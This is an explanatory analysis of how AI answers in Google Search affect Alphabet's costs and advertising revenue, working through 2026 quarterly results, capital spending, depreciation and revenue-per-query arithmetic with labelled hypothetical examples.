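# What AI search costs Alphabet

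## What was reported, and how Google Search earns and spends money

Google Search is free to use, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, pays for it by selling advertisements next to the results. Since 2024 Google has also put AI-written answers on its results pages, which affects both what a search costs the company and what it brings in. In late October 2026 Martin Gerke reported on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx that the growing use of AI in Google Search was causing Alphabet increasing economic difficulties. His headline began *Alphabet verbrennt Milliarden* ("Alphabet burns billions") and went on to describe Google's AI as becoming a problem for the company's own business.

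The article dates from the week Alphabet published its results for the third quarter of 2026. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.58 billion, and operating income, the profit from running the business, rose 30% to $40.58 billion. Net income fell 24%, mostly because Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies lost $8.66 billion in value after gaining $10.73 billion a year before, so the fall is poor evidence about AI in search.

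Alphabet's "Search and other" revenue, which comes from advertising on Google Search and on properties such as Gmail, Maps and Play, grew 12% to $63.35 billion, compared with 17% growth in the previous quarter. It made up about half of all revenue. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*, reported that this was the second slowdown in a row, and that one reason given was the lower advertising revenue from AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, noted that the day after the results was the worst for Alphabet's shares since the company went public in 2004.

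### From a query to a paid click

Alphabet earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising, according to its annual report. The report distinguishes brand advertising, meant to make people aware of a product, from performance advertising, meant to make them click. Search earns money mainly from clicks on ads.

Suppose a user types "running shoes for flat feet". Shops that sell such shoes have told Google in advance which searches they want to appear on and the most they would pay for a click. Before the page loads, Google runs an auction among them. An advertisement that nobody clicks brings in nothing, so Google weighs each bid by, among other things, its estimate of how likely the user is to click. As a result, the highest bid does not always win.

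Suppose one shop bids $3 a click and its advertisement has a 2% chance of being clicked, so showing it is worth 6 cents on average. A rival bids $2 but has a 5% chance, which makes its advertisement worth 10 cents, so the rival gets the top place. If the user clicks, the rival pays about the minimum it needed to stay ahead, rather than its full bid. That is $1.20, since 5% of $1.20 is 6 cents. If the user does not click, it pays nothing.

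Most searches earn Google no advertising revenue. Few advertisers bid on queries about the height of a mountain or the name of an actor, because the person asking is not about to buy anything. Even when a page is full of advertisements, most users click an ordinary link or leave. A minority of searches, for things like hotels, insurance or lawyers, pays for all the others. The kind of query that moves to AI answers may therefore matter more than the number that move. Alphabet would lose almost no advertising revenue if homework questions moved, but a lot if hotel searches did.

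Total click-based revenue is the number of paid clicks multiplied by the average price per click, or cost-per-click. Alphabet publishes the yearly change in each. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports the latest figures from the company's quarterly filing, in which paid clicks rose 8% and cost-per-click rose 4%. Together, these increases give revenue growth of about 12%, which matches the reported growth in "Search and other" revenue. Both the click figures and the revenue line include Gmail, Maps and Play, so neither measures search alone. The argument over AI depends on advertising revenue per query (the monetization rate), which can't be calculated without the number of queries.

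### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google first tried AI answers as an experiment called the Search Generative Experience. Fortune described it in 2023 as a single summarized answer with links to supporting websites, and asked whether it would generate revenue. The magazine called this Google's "innovator's dilemma", in which a company has to offer a new product even though it may reduce the profits of the old one.

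The general rollout began in May 2024 under the name AI Overviews. An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above the ordinary results of some searches. The page can still include links and advertisements, but a user who has read the summary has less reason to scroll down to them. That month, The Christian Science Monitor's *AI could transform internet search. Even Google is disrupting its own kingdom* described the rollout as Google in effect competing with its own search results.

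AI Mode, which Google opened to all US users in May 2025 and expanded globally that October, replaces the list of links with an AI answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. Alphabet's annual report presents it as a tool for more nuanced questions that "might have previously taken multiple searches". In *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Kanchwala reported from the third-quarter results that chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. Longer queries could help advertisers because they contain more detail about what the person wants. But AI Mode also removes the familiar results page and its established places for advertisements, and Google is still building the replacement. In the week of the results, Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries, according to Rijo.

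In a letter published with its 2025 annual report, Alphabet put AI Overviews at more than 2 billion monthly users in over 200 countries. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reports that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July 2026. These figures count people, however often they use the features, so they don't show what share of queries gets an AI answer. The AI Overviews figure is also weak evidence of demand, because Google shows the summaries unasked and, as Rijo points out, has no setting to turn them off. For AI Mode, daily queries per US user doubled between its launch and the end of 2025, which is a somewhat better sign of demand.

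The products are also becoming less distinct. Pichai said in July that Google had recently joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience". After the October call, Haynes (2026) concluded in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that traditional search was merging with them too. If so, outsiders will find it harder to separate what an "AI search" earns or costs from what any other search does.

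### What a search costs

For a traditional search, Google looks up the query in an index it has already built and ranks the pages it finds. For an AI answer, it usually has to do similar retrieval and then run a language model, which produces text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Each token requires another round of calculation on specialized chips, so long answers cost more than short ones. The serving cost is the expense of running the model, including chips, electricity and data centres, and Google pays it whether or not anyone clicks on an ad.

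Even a tiny increase in the cost of each search adds up because Google handles so many. The Christian Science Monitor reported about 99,000 Google searches a second in 2024, or about 8.6 billion a day. At that rate, an extra tenth of a cent per search would cost roughly $3.1 billion a year, a little over 1% of annual Search and other revenue at the third quarter's pace. Pichai said in July that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch, but he gave no amount.

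Alphabet pays for traffic separately from the cost of serving searches. Its *FAQs and General Information* defines traffic acquisition costs as payments to the partners who make Google's search available, such as browser makers, mobile carriers and phone manufacturers, and to websites that show Google's advertisements. The US Justice Department's first antitrust case against the company concerned its payments to be the default search engine. Many of these agreements give the partner a share of the advertising revenue, so the payment shrinks when a search earns less, but the cost of serving the search does not.

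Alphabet also spends money on data centres, and the accounting for them can mislead. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. The company spreads the cost of each asset over its useful life, and the part charged against profit each year is called depreciation. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so it falls by the full purchase price as soon as the company pays.

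If a company buys $600 million of servers and expects to use them for six years, its free cash flow drops by $600 million in the first year, but its profit drops by only $100 million. Depreciation then reduces profit by $100 million in each of the next five years, although the company spends no more cash on buying those servers. When a company buys more servers every year, the purchases reduce free cash flow immediately, while most of the depreciation comes later.

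Alphabet is in that position. Stegmüller reported in *Quartalszahlen*, on Hardwareluxx, that Alphabet's capital expenditure doubled to $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi told investors in October to expect a significant increase in 2027, according to Huamani (2026) in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it’s never done* that the large technology companies were spending more than they earn. That description, like "burning billions", could fit Alphabet only in terms of cash, because the company's business made $40.58 billion of operating income in a quarter.

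Alphabet's accounts don't reveal the cost of Search, either. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* explains that the company manages its technical infrastructure centrally and divides the cost, including depreciation, among its segments, generally by usage. Search belongs to the Google Services segment, which also includes YouTube, Android, Chrome and several other products. Alphabet publishes revenue for "Search and other", but not profit.

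### Three claims in one

A simple identity puts these pieces in order:

Search profit = number of queries × (revenue per query − cost per query)

AI can change all three quantities on the right, possibly in different directions. In this example, again with invented numbers, a traditional search earns 3 cents and costs 1 cent, while an AI Mode search earns 2 cents and costs 1.5 cents. Google starts with 100 traditional searches. It then introduces AI Mode, which handles 10 of those searches and 20 more that nobody would otherwise have made.

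| | Queries | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI Mode | 100 traditional | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| After AI Mode | 90 traditional, 30 AI Mode | $3.30 | $1.35 | $1.95 |

Queries are up 20%, revenue is up 10% and profit is slightly down. If all 30 AI Mode searches had been new, profit would have risen to $2.15, even though each earns less and costs more than a traditional search. At these margins of half a cent per AI Mode search and 2 cents per traditional search, profit is unchanged if a quarter of AI Mode searches replace traditional ones. Pichai maintains that AI Mode increases the total number of searches, and in October he reported the fastest growth in queries for five years.

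Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, compared that growth with the revenue figures. The title overstates a real contrast, because revenue did grow, only more slowly than before. It is also unclear what should count as a query. If one long question in AI Mode replaces four short searches, the count falls even though the user has done the same work, and if the user then asks five follow-up questions, it rises again. This makes revenue per query hard to compare between AI Mode and conventional search.

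The identity separates the reported problem into three claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that AI answers cost more to produce. Testing it requires estimating how many tokens a single answer uses, which chips process them, and how busy Google keeps those chips. Company totals can only set limits on the result. The size of the difference matters because ten times a tiny cost may still be small compared with the revenue from a search.

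Another claim is that AI answers earn less. The relevant evidence is what Alphabet's executives have said about the monetization rate, how paid clicks and prices have changed, whether people click less when they see an AI answer, and how advertisements perform inside one. AI Mode could earn less per query because the same query earns less there, or because people ask it questions that are less commercial. The AI answer itself has cost Alphabet revenue only in the first case.

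The claim in Gerke's main headline, that Alphabet is burning billions, is about how much its total AI spending strains its finances. One would test it by looking at cash flow, debt and spending commitments. It could be true even if AI answers in search cost nothing, because Alphabet also builds data centres to train its models and to rent out computing power through Google Cloud. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the third quarter to $30.71 billion, with an operating profit of $11.12 billion.

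## What Alphabet's accounts show about cost

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet made a larger operating profit than a year earlier but spent more cash than its business brought in. *谷歌的“大麻烦”* ("Google's 'big trouble'"), an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the cash figures. Capital expenditure rose 114% from a year earlier to $51.4 billion, while cash from operations fell 13% to $42.3 billion, leaving free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. Over twelve months, free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion, down from $73.6 billion a year earlier.

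The change happened quickly. The table below combines first-quarter figures from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) with later figures from Lounge Toritaro's Japanese investment blog post, *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026).

| 2026, $ billion | Operating income | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 39.7 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
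| Second quarter | 40.8 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Third quarter | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Operating income changed by about $1 billion over the three quarters, while free cash flow fell by $19 billion. Capital expenditure accounts for most of that fall, but two other items unrelated to AI answers in Search also reduced cash.

Alphabet designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and has begun selling them to customers who install them in their own data centres. Chips waiting to be sold count as inventory, so making them reduces cash from operations. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter shows inventory rising from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in six months, and Wallstreetcn reported after the October call that TPU inventory had helped make free cash flow negative. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from these sales in 2027, so some of this cash should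 come back.

The other is a $5.2 billion payment, which Rijo found in the third-quarter filing, for the European Union's fine over Android, Google's phone software. If Alphabet paid all of it during the quarter, it explains more than half of the negative free cash flow.

The shortfall will probably grow anyway. In July Alphabet raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63–73 billion for the last three months, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If operations bring in as much cash as in the third quarter, fourth-quarter free cash flow would be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion. Ashkenazi expects capital expenditure to increase significantly in 2027, which could widen the shortfall further.

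A year ago Alphabet's business paid for its data centres and had cash left over, but investors now help to pay for them. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, Rijo reported. It had already raised $56.2 billion of debt and almost $50 billion from common and preferred stock in the first half of the year. It bought back none of its own shares in that half, after spending $28.3 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. Alphabet isn't short of money, though. It held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, although $80.0 billion of that was SpaceX stock that it could not yet freely sell.

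### Why net income fell

Net income fell by $8.5 billion from a year earlier, entirely because of changes in the value of Alphabet's shareholdings. The $8.66 billion loss on them came mainly from SpaceX, according to 赵. It reduced net income by $6.7 billion after tax, according to the results as reported in EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Taxed at the same rate, the previous year's gain would have added about $8.3 billion. Without the loss and the gain, net income would have risen by roughly 24%, from $26.7 billion to $33.2 billion.

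The same holdings had raised the profit Alphabet reported in July. *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网, puts the second-quarter gain at $99.0 billion. Net income that quarter was $112.2 billion, nearly three times operating income. Because so much of it came from investments, that profit is not evidence that AI search was making money.

Operating income is the better measure here because it leaves out shareholdings, but its 30% rise also needs correcting for fines. The third quarter of 2025 included a $3.5 billion charge for a European Commission fine over Google's advertising technology, while the third quarter of 2026 included a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Without the fines, operating income rose about 20%, more slowly than revenue, and the operating margin fell from about 34% to under 33%.

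### Why cash falls long before profit

Depreciation explains how Alphabet can double its capital expenditure with so little effect on profit. Ashkenazi said in April that about 60% of the first quarter's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers, and the other 40% on data centres and networking equipment. In 2023 Alphabet lengthened the period over which it depreciates servers from four years to six. It has depreciated buildings over seven to 25 years. The example below applies the 60/40 split to all of the third quarter's capital expenditure, and depreciates everything except servers over 20 years. This slightly understates depreciation, because networking equipment doesn't last that long.

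| | Purchase price | Assumed life | Depreciation per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $30.8 billion | 6 years | $1.28 billion |
| Data centres and networking | $20.6 billion | 20 years | $0.26 billion |
| Total | $51.4 billion | | $1.54 billion |

These purchases will reduce profit only once the equipment is in use, and then by about $1.5 billion a quarter, or 3% of what they took from free cash flow.

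But the charges accumulate. If Alphabet spent $51.4 billion every quarter from now on, depreciation on the new purchases would reach $6.2 billion a quarter after one year, $18.5 billion after three and $37 billion after six. The last figure is almost as much as the whole company's operating income in the third quarter of 2026. Depreciation would then grow more slowly, because the oldest servers would be fully written off. To keep profit at its current level over those years, Alphabet would need much more revenue from Search, Cloud or something else.

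Alphabet's depreciation has only begun to reflect its recent spending on property and equipment. In the first half of 2026, the company recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation, up 43% from a year earlier, and spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment, up 103%. Some cash payments lag as well. At the end of June, Alphabet had $29.1 billion of unpaid bills for property and equipment, up from $10.6 billion a year before.

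Profit also depends on the assumption that servers last six years. If better chips make AI servers obsolete after three years, the servers in the example cost $2.6 billion a quarter, twice as much as shown.

The depreciation figure also gives a rough limit on what AI search could have cost so far. The $13.6 billion covers every server and building Alphabet owns, including those that serve YouTube and Cloud customers. Even if Search alone had used them all, depreciation would have taken only 11% of Search and other revenue in the same six months. Electricity and staff are extra, but the accounts don't list them separately. For comparison, Alphabet paid $15.2 billion in traffic acquisition costs in the first quarter alone, more than its depreciation for all six months.

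### The profit of Google Services

Alphabet doesn't publish a profit figure for Search alone. The closest figure is the profit of Google Services, the segment that includes Search. Alphabet divides infrastructure costs by usage, so Google Services is charged more when Search uses more chips. If AI answers cost Google much more than they brought in, the segment's margin should eventually shrink.

Google Services' operating margin grew until the spring of 2026. In the first quarter of that year, the segment had operating income of $40.6 billion, a margin of 45.3%. A year earlier, it had made $32.7 billion on revenue of $77.3 billion, a margin of 42.3% (Alphabet, 2026). Google rolled out AI Mode between those two quarters, and other gains in the segment more than covered whatever AI answers cost.

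This test leaves out the cost of shared AI research, which includes developing Alphabet's general models. Alphabet records that cost under "Alphabet-level activities", together with some corporate costs, rather than under Google Services. Alphabet (2026) describes the line as mainly shared AI research and development. It more than doubled, from $2.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $5.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025. AI Mode could not exist without the models, so a stricter test subtracts these costs from the profit of Services.

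One can calculate Google Services' profit after all Alphabet-level costs by taking Alphabet's total operating income, subtracting Google Cloud's profit, and adding back the losses of Other Bets, the group of newer ventures that includes the driverless-car company Waymo. This method assigns too much of the cost to Services, since Cloud sells access to the same models but is charged nothing here for the shared research.

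| Quarter | Google Services revenue | Profit after Alphabet-level costs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $82.5 billion | $29.7 billion | 36.0% |
| Q3 2025 | $87.1 billion | $29.1 billion | 33.4% |
| Q4 2025 | $95.9 billion | $34.2 billion | 35.7% |
| Q1 2026 | $89.6 billion | $35.2 billion | 39.3% |
| Q2 2026 | $94.5 billion | $33.8 billion | 35.7% |
| Q3 2026 | $96.3 billion | $31.5 billion | 32.7% |

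These figures look worse for Alphabet than the headline results. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, revenue rose by $6.7 billion and profit fell by $3.7 billion, though exchange rates had improved the first-quarter results, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline. The margin was only slightly lower than a year earlier, but the $3.5 billion fine had reduced the 2025 figure. Excluding fines in both years, profit was flat at about $32.5 billion while revenue grew 11%, and the margin fell from 37.4% to 33.8%.

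So something was reducing profit outside Cloud by the autumn of 2026. If the margin had stayed at 37.4%, profit would have been about $3.5 billion higher in the third quarter. If AI search caused all of that shortfall, through higher costs and lost advertising, it would be costing Alphabet 5% to 6% of Search and other revenue. This is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, because savings elsewhere could be hiding a larger effect.

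AI search is unlikely to be responsible for all of the pressure on Alphabet's margin. In the second quarter, research and development expenses rose 32% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 24%. Cost of revenues, which includes most of the expense of answering queries, rose 18%. These figures cover the whole company, so Cloud's rapid growth affects them too, but they suggest that developing models was reducing the margin more than serving answers was.

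The Gemini app, Google's separate AI assistant, is another likely cause. It has a billion users and, as of April, carried no advertising. Alphabet counts Gemini subscriptions as Google Services revenue, and presumably charges the cost of serving the app's free users to the same segment. It also named marketing for the app as a main reason sales and marketing expenses rose 23% in the first quarter. An AI answer in the app may cost about as much to produce as one in AI Mode, but only AI Mode is part of Search. The growth of Search and other revenue also slowed in the third quarter, which lowers the margin even if costs grow no faster than before.

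### Future commitments

Alphabet has promised to buy far more than it has bought so far. Rijo lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in the third-quarter filing, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Three months earlier the total was $811 billion, up nearly $500 billion in one quarter, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which took the figures from Bloomberg. About $200.7 billion of the June total was short-term.

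Press totals for October varied with what each article included. 赵 added $152 billion of leases and other obligations to the purchases, for a total of $1,076 billion, which matches the $1.08 trillion in Rijo's summary. Of that $152 billion, $130.5 billion is for data centre and energy leases that have not yet started.

| Commitments at the end of September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Purchases | 924.4 |
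| Leases not yet started | 130.5 |
| Other obligations | about 21.5 |
| Total as reported | about 1,076 |
| Backstops and guarantees, not in that total | 98.5 |

Leaving the guarantees out makes sense because they require Google to pay for other companies' data centres or power equipment only if someone else fails to, so it may never pay most of the money. But the guarantees have grown very fast. Alphabet's note *Commitments and Contingencies* put the most the company might have to pay under its financial guarantees at $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, all of it related to power equipment.

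Most of the trillion-dollar total is not a liability, although 赵 calls it one. A purchase commitment generally becomes a liability when the supplier delivers, and Alphabet's total liabilities at the end of June were $281.5 billion. Adding the commitments to the capital expenditure plans would also count the same money twice, since a server ordered today becomes capital expenditure when it arrives. The commitments do make it harder for Alphabet to cut spending if AI earns less than expected, because a signed contract is much harder to cancel than a plan for 2028.

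Very little of this can be confidently attributed to Search. Alphabet's customers have signed contracts worth $567.7 billion in future revenue, including $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. In June, when the total was $519.5 billion, Cloud accounted for all but $5.6 billion. Much of what Alphabet has agreed to buy must be for serving those customers.

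### How Alphabet divides its computing

Michael Nathanson, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, asked Pichai in April how he divides computing power between Google's own projects and outside customers when there isn't enough. Pichai said he starts with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, needs to train its most advanced models. Alphabet then makes long-range plans for established businesses such as Search and YouTube, and for the demand it sees in Cloud. He gave no percentages, so his answer doesn't show what share of the $51.4 billion to assign to Search.

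Cloud provided about 60% of the growth in Alphabet's revenue over the year to the third quarter, and 80% of the growth in its operating income. Cloud's operating margin reached 36.2%. Cloud's growth suggests that much of the spending on data centres supports it, so an investor who objects to that spending is largely objecting to investment in Alphabet's fastest-growing business. Search may still use much of the new equipment, because a free service with billions of users can need a lot of computing without adding revenue.

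The shortage of computing capacity also creates a cost that the accounts leave out. Pichai said Cloud would have earned more in the first quarter if Alphabet had been able to meet demand. While the shortage lasts, any chip that Google uses to write answers in AI Mode is one it can't rent to a Cloud customer. The accounts charge Search for the chip's depreciation and electricity, but not for the profit Alphabet would have made by renting it out. AI search could therefore cost Alphabet more than even a complete set of internal accounts would show. If Alphabet builds enough data centres to end the shortage, this extra cost will disappear, but it will then have to find uses for all of them.

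Alphabet's annual report for 2027 will give somewhat more detail, because a new US accounting rule will require companies to break down their main expense lines by type, such as depreciation and employee pay. The breakdown should show how much of the cost of running Alphabet's products comes from equipment. It will cover the whole company, with no separate line for Search.

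## What executives' statements and advertising figures show about revenue

In 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Overviews earned money at approximately the same rate as traditional search. On 28 October 2026 he told them that the growth of AI Mode had held back Search revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". The two statements are compatible because an AI Overview appears on a results page that keeps its usual places for advertisements, while AI Mode replaces that page. Ehsan (2026) reported the second remark under the headline *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*, which doesn't distinguish AI Mode from AI Overviews.

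The statement about AI Overviews is vague because Google didn't explain what it was comparing. If it compared the same queries between users who saw an Overview and users who didn't, an equal rate would mean that the summaries cost it little advertising revenue. If it compared the average search that has an Overview with the average search that doesn't, the result would depend mostly on which kinds of questions get one. Either way, a gain on other searches can offset a loss on hotel searches in the average.

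In December 2025 Google also began testing a way for phone users to go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode, according to Rijo. Someone who searches for a hotel, reads the Overview and then asks three more questions in AI Mode may have made one search that earns Google the usual rate and three that earn it less.

Between Schindler's two statements, Google reported growing use of its AI features quarter after quarter, while revenue growth first sped up and then slowed. In October 2025, Google said that query growth had increased largely because of AI Overviews and AI Mode (quoted in Gadget Hacks). Pichai announced that queries were at an all-time high in the first quarter of 2026 (Peters, *Google Search queries reach all-time high in Q1 2026*). Revenue growth slowed the next quarter, after four quarters of acceleration (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year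 Of Acceleration*).

| Quarter | Growth of Search and other revenue | What Google said about usage |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 14.5% | Query growth had increased, largely because of AI features |
| Q4 2025 | 17% | Daily AI Mode queries per US user had doubled since launch |
| Q1 2026 | 19% | Queries were at an all-time high |
| Q2 2026 | 17% | People were adopting one search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode |
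| Q3 2026 | 12% | Queries were growing at the fastest rate in five years |

AI Mode was already spreading while revenue growth accelerated, so its spread alone can't explain the slowdown. Either AI Mode was too small to affect revenue growth much until the middle of 2026, or something else had been offsetting its effect.

### Google's reasons for the slowdown

Schindler made the October remark when an analyst asked why faster query growth wasn't producing faster revenue growth. He gave four reasons, starting with exchange rates, which he described as the largest single cause of the slowdown since the second quarter. He also said that some retailers in Asia and the Pacific had cut their advertising after the European Union ended its customs exemption for low-value parcels, and that media and entertainment companies' spending had returned to normal after the football World Cup. AI Mode was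 the last reason he gave. Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, added that strong growth in late 2025 made the comparison with a year earlier harder. The Register's report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), gave AI Mode as the only cause.

When the dollar strengthens, a click that a German shop pays for in euros brings in fewer dollars. Duane Forrester (2026), who writes about search, noted that currency movements had added about one percentage point to Alphabet's total revenue growth in the second quarter and slightly reduced it in the third. He estimated that they explained one to two points of Search's five-point slowdown. On that estimate, currency could be the largest single cause, but other causes would still account for most of the slowdown.

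His estimate assumes that Search is about as exposed to exchange rates as the rest of Alphabet. If Cloud customers mostly pay in dollars, the whole effect falls on the other three-quarters of revenue, and his upper figure rises to about 2.5 points. 赵 reported that Schindler expects exchange rates to keep hurting Search in the fourth quarter.

The stronger year-earlier quarter, which Ashkenazi pointed out, is at least as important. Search growth had risen from 12% in the second quarter of 2025 to 14.5% in the third, so revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was compared with a higher base. Measured over two years, growth slowed only from about 30% to 28%.

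Revenue was almost flat from the second quarter to the third, at $63.27 billion and then $63.35 billion, which a strong 2025 doesn't explain. Between the same two quarters, it had grown about 2% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. Forrester's figures suggest that currency accounts for about one point of the difference. The Asian retailers, the World Cup and AI Mode would then together account for very roughly one to three points, or $0.6–1.9 billion. This range is a guide to how much more AI Mode could have cost Google in the third quarter than in the second. The total cost could be larger, because AI Mode searches were presumably earning less before July too.

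The two remaining reasons look fairly weak. The World Cup ran from 11 June to 19 July, so almost half of it fell in the third quarter, although advertisers may have spent more in the weeks before it. The United States ended a similar exemption for low-value parcels in 2025, but Search growth still accelerated that year.

### Paid clicks and their price

Alphabet's quarterly filing provides a partial check on these explanations. In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and cost-per-click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123). According to a summary by the software company VectorShift, both had risen 7% a year earlier, which also matches the growth reported then (1.07 × 1.07 = 1.145).

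The number of clicks grew slightly faster than in the third quarter of 2025, and their price grew more slowly. Exchange rates could cause that, as could a fall in the share of clicks that go to expensive ads, such as those for insurance.

Within 2026, however, growth in paid clicks slowed while growth in cost-per-click hardly changed. Rijo reports that paid clicks grew 11% and cost-per-click 4% over the first nine months, so clicks must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half before slowing to 8% in the third quarter.

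Most of Google's explanations should affect the price per click rather than the number of clicks. A stronger dollar lowers the dollar value of a foreign click but doesn't change whether people click. When a retailer leaves an auction, another ad usually takes its place, and the winner pays less because it faces a weaker rival. AI Mode is the explanation most likely to reduce the number of clicks, since it removes many of the places where users could click on an ad.

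That isn't good evidence against AI Mode, because the comparison with 2025 was harder in the third quarter than in the second. According to VectorShift, paid clicks grew only 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 7% in the third. The slowdown almost disappears over two years if clicks in the second quarter of 2026 grew at the average rate for that half-year. On that assumption, two-year growth was about 17% in the second quarter and about 16% in the third.

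If AI Mode takes away clicks that were cheaper than average, the average price of the remaining clicks rises even though no advertiser pays more. A steady 4% could therefore reflect a currency loss offset by a change in the kinds of click. Alphabet publishes no breakdown by country, type of advertiser or product that would separate the two effects.

### Queries without a number

Pichai gave no figure for the record query growth he reported in October, and he claimed the five-year record only for total queries. He said commercial queries were also growing, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call.

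Without a figure for query growth, nobody outside Google can tell whether revenue per query rose or fell. It fell if queries grew by more than 12%, and paid clicks per query fell if queries grew by more than 8%. The table shows the change in each at a few possible growth rates, ignoring the Gmail, Maps and Play advertising that Alphabet includes in its revenue and paid-click figures.

| If queries grew by | Revenue per query | Paid clicks per query |
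|---|---|---|
| 6% | up 6% | up 2% |
| 12% | unchanged | down 4% |
| 16% | down 3% | down 7% |
| 20% | down 7% | down 10% |

The top row is possible even if query growth is at a five-year high. If queries had grown by 3% to 5% a year since 2021, growth of 6% would be a record, and the average search would be earning more than before. The contrast between booming queries and slowing revenue that Forrester and many headlines emphasized depends on how fast queries grew, which Google hasn't published.

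What counts as a query may also have changed. Gadget Hacks noted that Google didn't say in its remarks whether a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a separate query. If it does, revenue per query could fall even if Google earned the same amount from the user.

### How a change in mix lowers the average

Suppose that an AI Mode query earns 40% as much as a traditional one, and that AI Mode's share of all queries rises from 5% to 15%. These numbers are invented, since Google has published neither. Setting the revenue from a traditional query at 1, the average per query is:

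Average = 1 − (AI Mode's share × 0.6)

The average falls from 0.97 to 0.91, or by about 6%, although neither kind of query earns less than before. The effect on total revenue depends on where the AI Mode queries come from.

| | Traditional queries | AI Mode queries | Total revenue | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95 | 5 | 97 | 0.97 |
| After, if the new AI Mode queries replace traditional ones | 85 | 15 | 91 | 0.91 |
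| After, if they are all additional | 95 | 16.8 | 101.7 | 0.91 |

Google loses 6% of its revenue if AI Mode queries replace traditional ones, but gains about 5% if nobody would otherwise have made those queries. Revenue per query is the same in both cases, so even a published figure for it wouldn't show whether AI Mode was costing Google money.

Schindler said in October that the majority of AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that they don't replace traditional searches. User studies can test that claim, but Google could still lose money even if it is true. In this example, each additional query brings in 0.4 and each one that replaces a traditional search loses 0.6, so Google loses money unless at least 60% of the new queries are additional, before counting any difference in serving costs. More generally, a bare majority prevents a loss only if an AI Mode query earns at least half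 as much as the search it replaces.

The 60% figure assumes that each AI Mode query replaces one average search. Alphabet promotes AI Mode for questions that used to take several searches. If each query replaced two searches, at least 80% of the new queries would have to be additional. But the searches that move to AI Mode may have earned little. Schindler described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", the advertising industry's term for early research by people who aren't ready to buy, and such queries would probably earn less on an ordinary results page too.

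Some of the people asking might also have gone to a rival's chatbot if Google had no AI Mode. Google would then have earned nothing from their queries, so the 0.4 it earns from them is all additional revenue, even if they look like replacements in its own data.

### Is the AI Mode effect temporary?

Forrester's main objection is that only one of the reasons Google gives, the growth of AI Mode, won't go away by itself. Currency movements reverse or drop out of the yearly comparison, the World Cup is over, advertisers adjust to new customs rules, and the effect of a strong 2025 fades after a few quarters. AI Mode keeps growing because Google is promoting it, and every query it adds comes at the lower rate. Forrester discloses that he runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, so he has an interest in people taking those answers seriously. But his argument doesn't rely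 on his own data, and he correctly identifies the cause that Google itself is increasing.

Even so, lower earnings from AI Mode would reduce growth only while AI Mode's share of queries was rising. In the example above, if the share rises from 5% to 15% and stays there, average revenue per query falls by 6% and then levels off. Google's business would then grow at its old rate but remain permanently smaller than it might have been. If the share rose to 50%, the average would drop to 0.70, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how far AI Mode spreads.

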